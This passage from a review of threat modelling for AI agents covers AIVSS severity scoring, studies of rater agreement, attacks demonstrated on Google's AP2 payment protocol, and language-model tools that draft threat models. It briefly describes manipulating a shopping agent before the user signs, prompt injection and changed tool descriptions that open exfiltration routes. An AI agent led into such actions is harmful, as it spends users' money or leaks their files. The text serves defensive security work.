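The uplift can also outweigh the flaw's own severity. In an agent with the same ten ratings, a flaw with a CVSS score of only 0.1 would get an AIVSS score of 7.3, which is High. OWASP responds that a large uplift means the team should restrict the agent and not just repair the flaw. That makes sense for one finding, but a team with 50 small flaws in a powerful agent would have 50 High scores, which would barely help it decide what to fix first.

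Strong protection lowers a score by at most a third. OWASP calls this limit provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their protections work.

### Whether raters agree

AIVSS scores are only as consistent as the people who supply the inputs. The best evidence on CVSS is *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 196 people who use the system. Participants disagreed about common types of flaw, especially on where an attack comes from, whether it needs a user's help and whether it affects other systems.

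Nine months after participants in a study rated security flaws with CVSS, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% of those 59 changed the severity of at least one. Work experience and knowledge of the documentation explained less of the inconsistency than the CVSS metrics did. About 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% found it useful.

Wunder and colleagues tested CVSS version 3.1. Version 4.0 replaces the metric for effects on other systems, which may have removed one source of disagreement between assessors. But AIVSS requires ten further ratings.

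In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) analysed Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. They used MAESTRO to list 48 threats and scored them with AIVSS. They then used eight independent raters to test whether other experts would assign the same AIVSS severity bands.

This is a fairly lenient test, because bands are easier to agree on than exact scores. In the published analysis, 40 of the 48 threats never reached High, so raters could often agree with it just by avoiding the top bands. The raters were also given threats that someone else had found, so the study didn't test whether eight analysts would find the same 48 on their own, which would probably be harder.

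A common measure that corrects for lucky agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with three other systems for scoring software flaws and found almost no agreement beyond chance, with kappa values between −0.01 and 0.01 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance). Some disagreement is reasonable because the systems measure different things. But OWASP wants teams to combine AIVSS with one of the three, a set of decision trees called SSVC, and teams should expect the two to conflict often.

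### From a rating to a successful attack

Researchers could test whether severity ratings are valid by attacking the system with equal effort for threats from every severity band and comparing the success rates. Aviv and colleagues did part of this by demonstrating all eight High threats in five attacks, using an AP2 system they built themselves because no complete public one was available. In AP2, a signature protects a purchase after the user approves it, but an attacker can manipulate the agent beforehand so that the user's valid signature covers the wrong purchase.

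The demonstrations confirm that the High threats are real, but they can't show that those threats are more dangerous than the other 40, which they didn't cover. Low ratings also need testing, because in the Texas Tech study of a network monitor, one of the lowest-ranked threats turned out to take little effort.

AIVSS makes such a comparison difficult because it has no input for a measured success rate. Once a working demonstration exists, an attack that succeeds once in 200 attempts gets the same multiplier as one that succeeds every time. MATRA does let analysts use test results to improve its expert ratings. A success rate also depends on the attacker's skill and number of attempts, so a rating would have to specify both to be checkable.

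The evidence that threat modelling helps is weaker still. None of these studies compared teams that used a threat model with similar teams that didn't, or counted incidents afterwards. Such a study would be slow and expensive, partly because serious incidents are rare and companies often don't disclose them. For now, the case for threat modelling rests on individual flaws that teams found and fixed, and on practitioners' experience.

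### Drafting threat models with language models

Threat modelling takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried to give part of the work to language models. Some tests covered only sorting known threats into STRIDE's categories. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), the best of five models reached 72% accuracy on threats to 5G mobile networks. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on the same kind of task. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to be reliable.

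These figures may understate what current models can do. They also depend on an answer key, and human experts put prompt injection in at least three STRIDE categories, so an answer marked wrong may be defensible.

ThreatForest, a tool from Amazon Web Services, attempts much more of the job. Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026), in *THREATFOREST*, describe how it turns a code repository into attack trees:

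1. An agent reads the repository and summarises the services, data flows and login methods. A person checks the summary.
2. Another agent interviews the person about the project, starting with its stage of deployment.
3. A third agent lists threats. The person can remove false alarms, change priorities and point out omissions.
4. For each threat, further agents build an attack tree and propose defences. A smaller model, ATTACK-BERT, matches each step of the tree to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.
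5. Ordinary code checks the structure of the results at each stage and compiles the report.

Leo and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to run it on seven sample applications, including a chatbot and a travel booking system. For comparison, they had a single agent with the same model and repositories produce everything in one output. The quality scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

| | ThreatForest | Single call |
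|---|---|---|
| Quality of threat descriptions | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Quality of attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Share of defensible matches to known techniques | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Quality of proposed defences | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

Leo and colleagues blame the low matching score on ATTACK-BERT. Like a retrieval system, it picks the technique with the closest vector, which may have similar wording but a different meaning. In one tree, it matched an insider's database permissions to "Serverless Execution", a technique for running code. The single call had no such matching step, and Claude named the techniques from what it had learned in training.

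That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of ATTACK-BERT. Leo and colleagues write that both methods matched the same attack steps, but the single call wrote its own, much shorter trees, whose steps may have been easier to match. A cleaner test would be to have Claude name the techniques for ThreatForest's 240 steps.

ThreatForest still produced more defensible matches in total, about 65 per application compared with about 55 for the single call, but a reviewer would have to find them among roughly 175 bad ones. The single call looks like the better starting point for a small team, while ThreatForest's longer trees might suit a company with people to check them.

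Language models also did the scoring. Three rated each item, and a fourth could confirm or lower their scores. On the technique matches, the raters agreed 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. A judge from another model family agreed with the panel on 12 of 14 sampled matches. This makes the low matching score fairly credible, but all of these models could make the same mistakes. Human experts could correct the scores later, but the results were published before any such review.

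The scores don't measure how many threats ThreatForest missed. It listed exactly 12 threats for every application, which suggests that the tool's design determines the number rather than the applications.

The STRIDE GPT tool uses a language model to draft threat models. Aviv and colleagues used it to check the coverage of their AP2 threat list. Such a check can reveal threats that people overlooked, but it doesn't fairly compare the tool with human experts. A fair comparison would require both to analyse the same unfamiliar system, and someone else to check every threat that either found.

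*Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach*, a master's thesis (Wäspi, 2025), uses separate stages for two tasks that other tools often combine. One stage proposes threats from a data flow diagram, and the other checks whether given threats apply. Testing the stages separately shows whether a tool misses threats or fails to reject irrelevant ones. The evaluation relied on interviews, so it measured experts' opinions of the output.

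### Filling gaps in a diagram

All these tools need a reasonably accurate description of the system, which older industrial plants often lack. *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2026) presents ASTRAL, a tool that uses a language model to reconstruct the missing parts from whatever diagrams exist. The model then identifies threats and attack paths and produces a risk score.

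The tests covered a medical network, a solar power installation and a heating system in Ukraine that malware had shut down for two days. In all three cases, the tool found fewer trust boundaries without the diagrams. For the solar installation, the average number found fell from 6.5 to 3.7.

It is much less clear whether the boundaries it found were real, because Huang and colleagues had no complete diagram to compare them with. Two changes to the model's settings raised the average number found in the medical network from 4.8 to 7.9 and 8.6, but the extra boundaries could be invented. The researchers attribute the increases to greater randomness, which the first change does produce, but the second makes the model's output less random.

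Fourteen security practitioners, all from one researcher's professional network, rated the tool 4.64 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.00 for trustworthiness. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the survey measured opinions, not accuracy. The tool gave the heating system a risk score of 21.12%, which is far too precise for a system whose design it had partly inferred. A reconstructed diagram is probably best used to identify questions for the plant's engineers.

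### When the system changes

Even an accurate threat model can become outdated when the system changes. Two security studies examined version 0.1 of AP2, in which the user normally approves each purchase. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added protection against reused payment approvals and also let agents buy things after the user has left. Some of the studies' findings no longer applied, and the new mode needed its own analysis.

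An agent can change much faster than a protocol. If it discovers tools through MCP while it runs, the diagram may show an arrow to a server but not the tools the server currently offers. A new tool that sends messages gives the agent a way to send out any file it can already read. A permission change can also create a new threat without adding a component, such as when an administrator gives a read-only database account write access.

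Published advice mostly concerns when to update a threat model. Wäspi cites OWASP's recommendation to revisit it after a new feature, a security incident or a change in architecture or infrastructure. For agents, AIVSS also recommends updates when new tools, models, memory stores or outside connections are added, when new attacks are observed, and on a regular schedule. Assessors using AIVSS should also consider how a change interacts with the existing system.

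These triggers work only if somebody notices the change. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the application didn't report that a tool's description had changed. A team therefore needs a record of the system that its threat model describes. Baek and colleagues give a list for repeating experiments that also suits this purpose: the model version and settings, prompts, tool versions, permissions, starting memory and the arrangement of agents. Software could compare most of these with the running system and alert the team to differences.

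Aviv and colleagues automate a further step for AP2. Their scanner works out how a company has deployed the protocol, selects the threats that apply and runs the matching checks. A company could run it again after every change. They tested it only on the system they had built. The scanner checks only for threats already on their list, so people still have to work out whether a new tool makes a new kind of attack possible.
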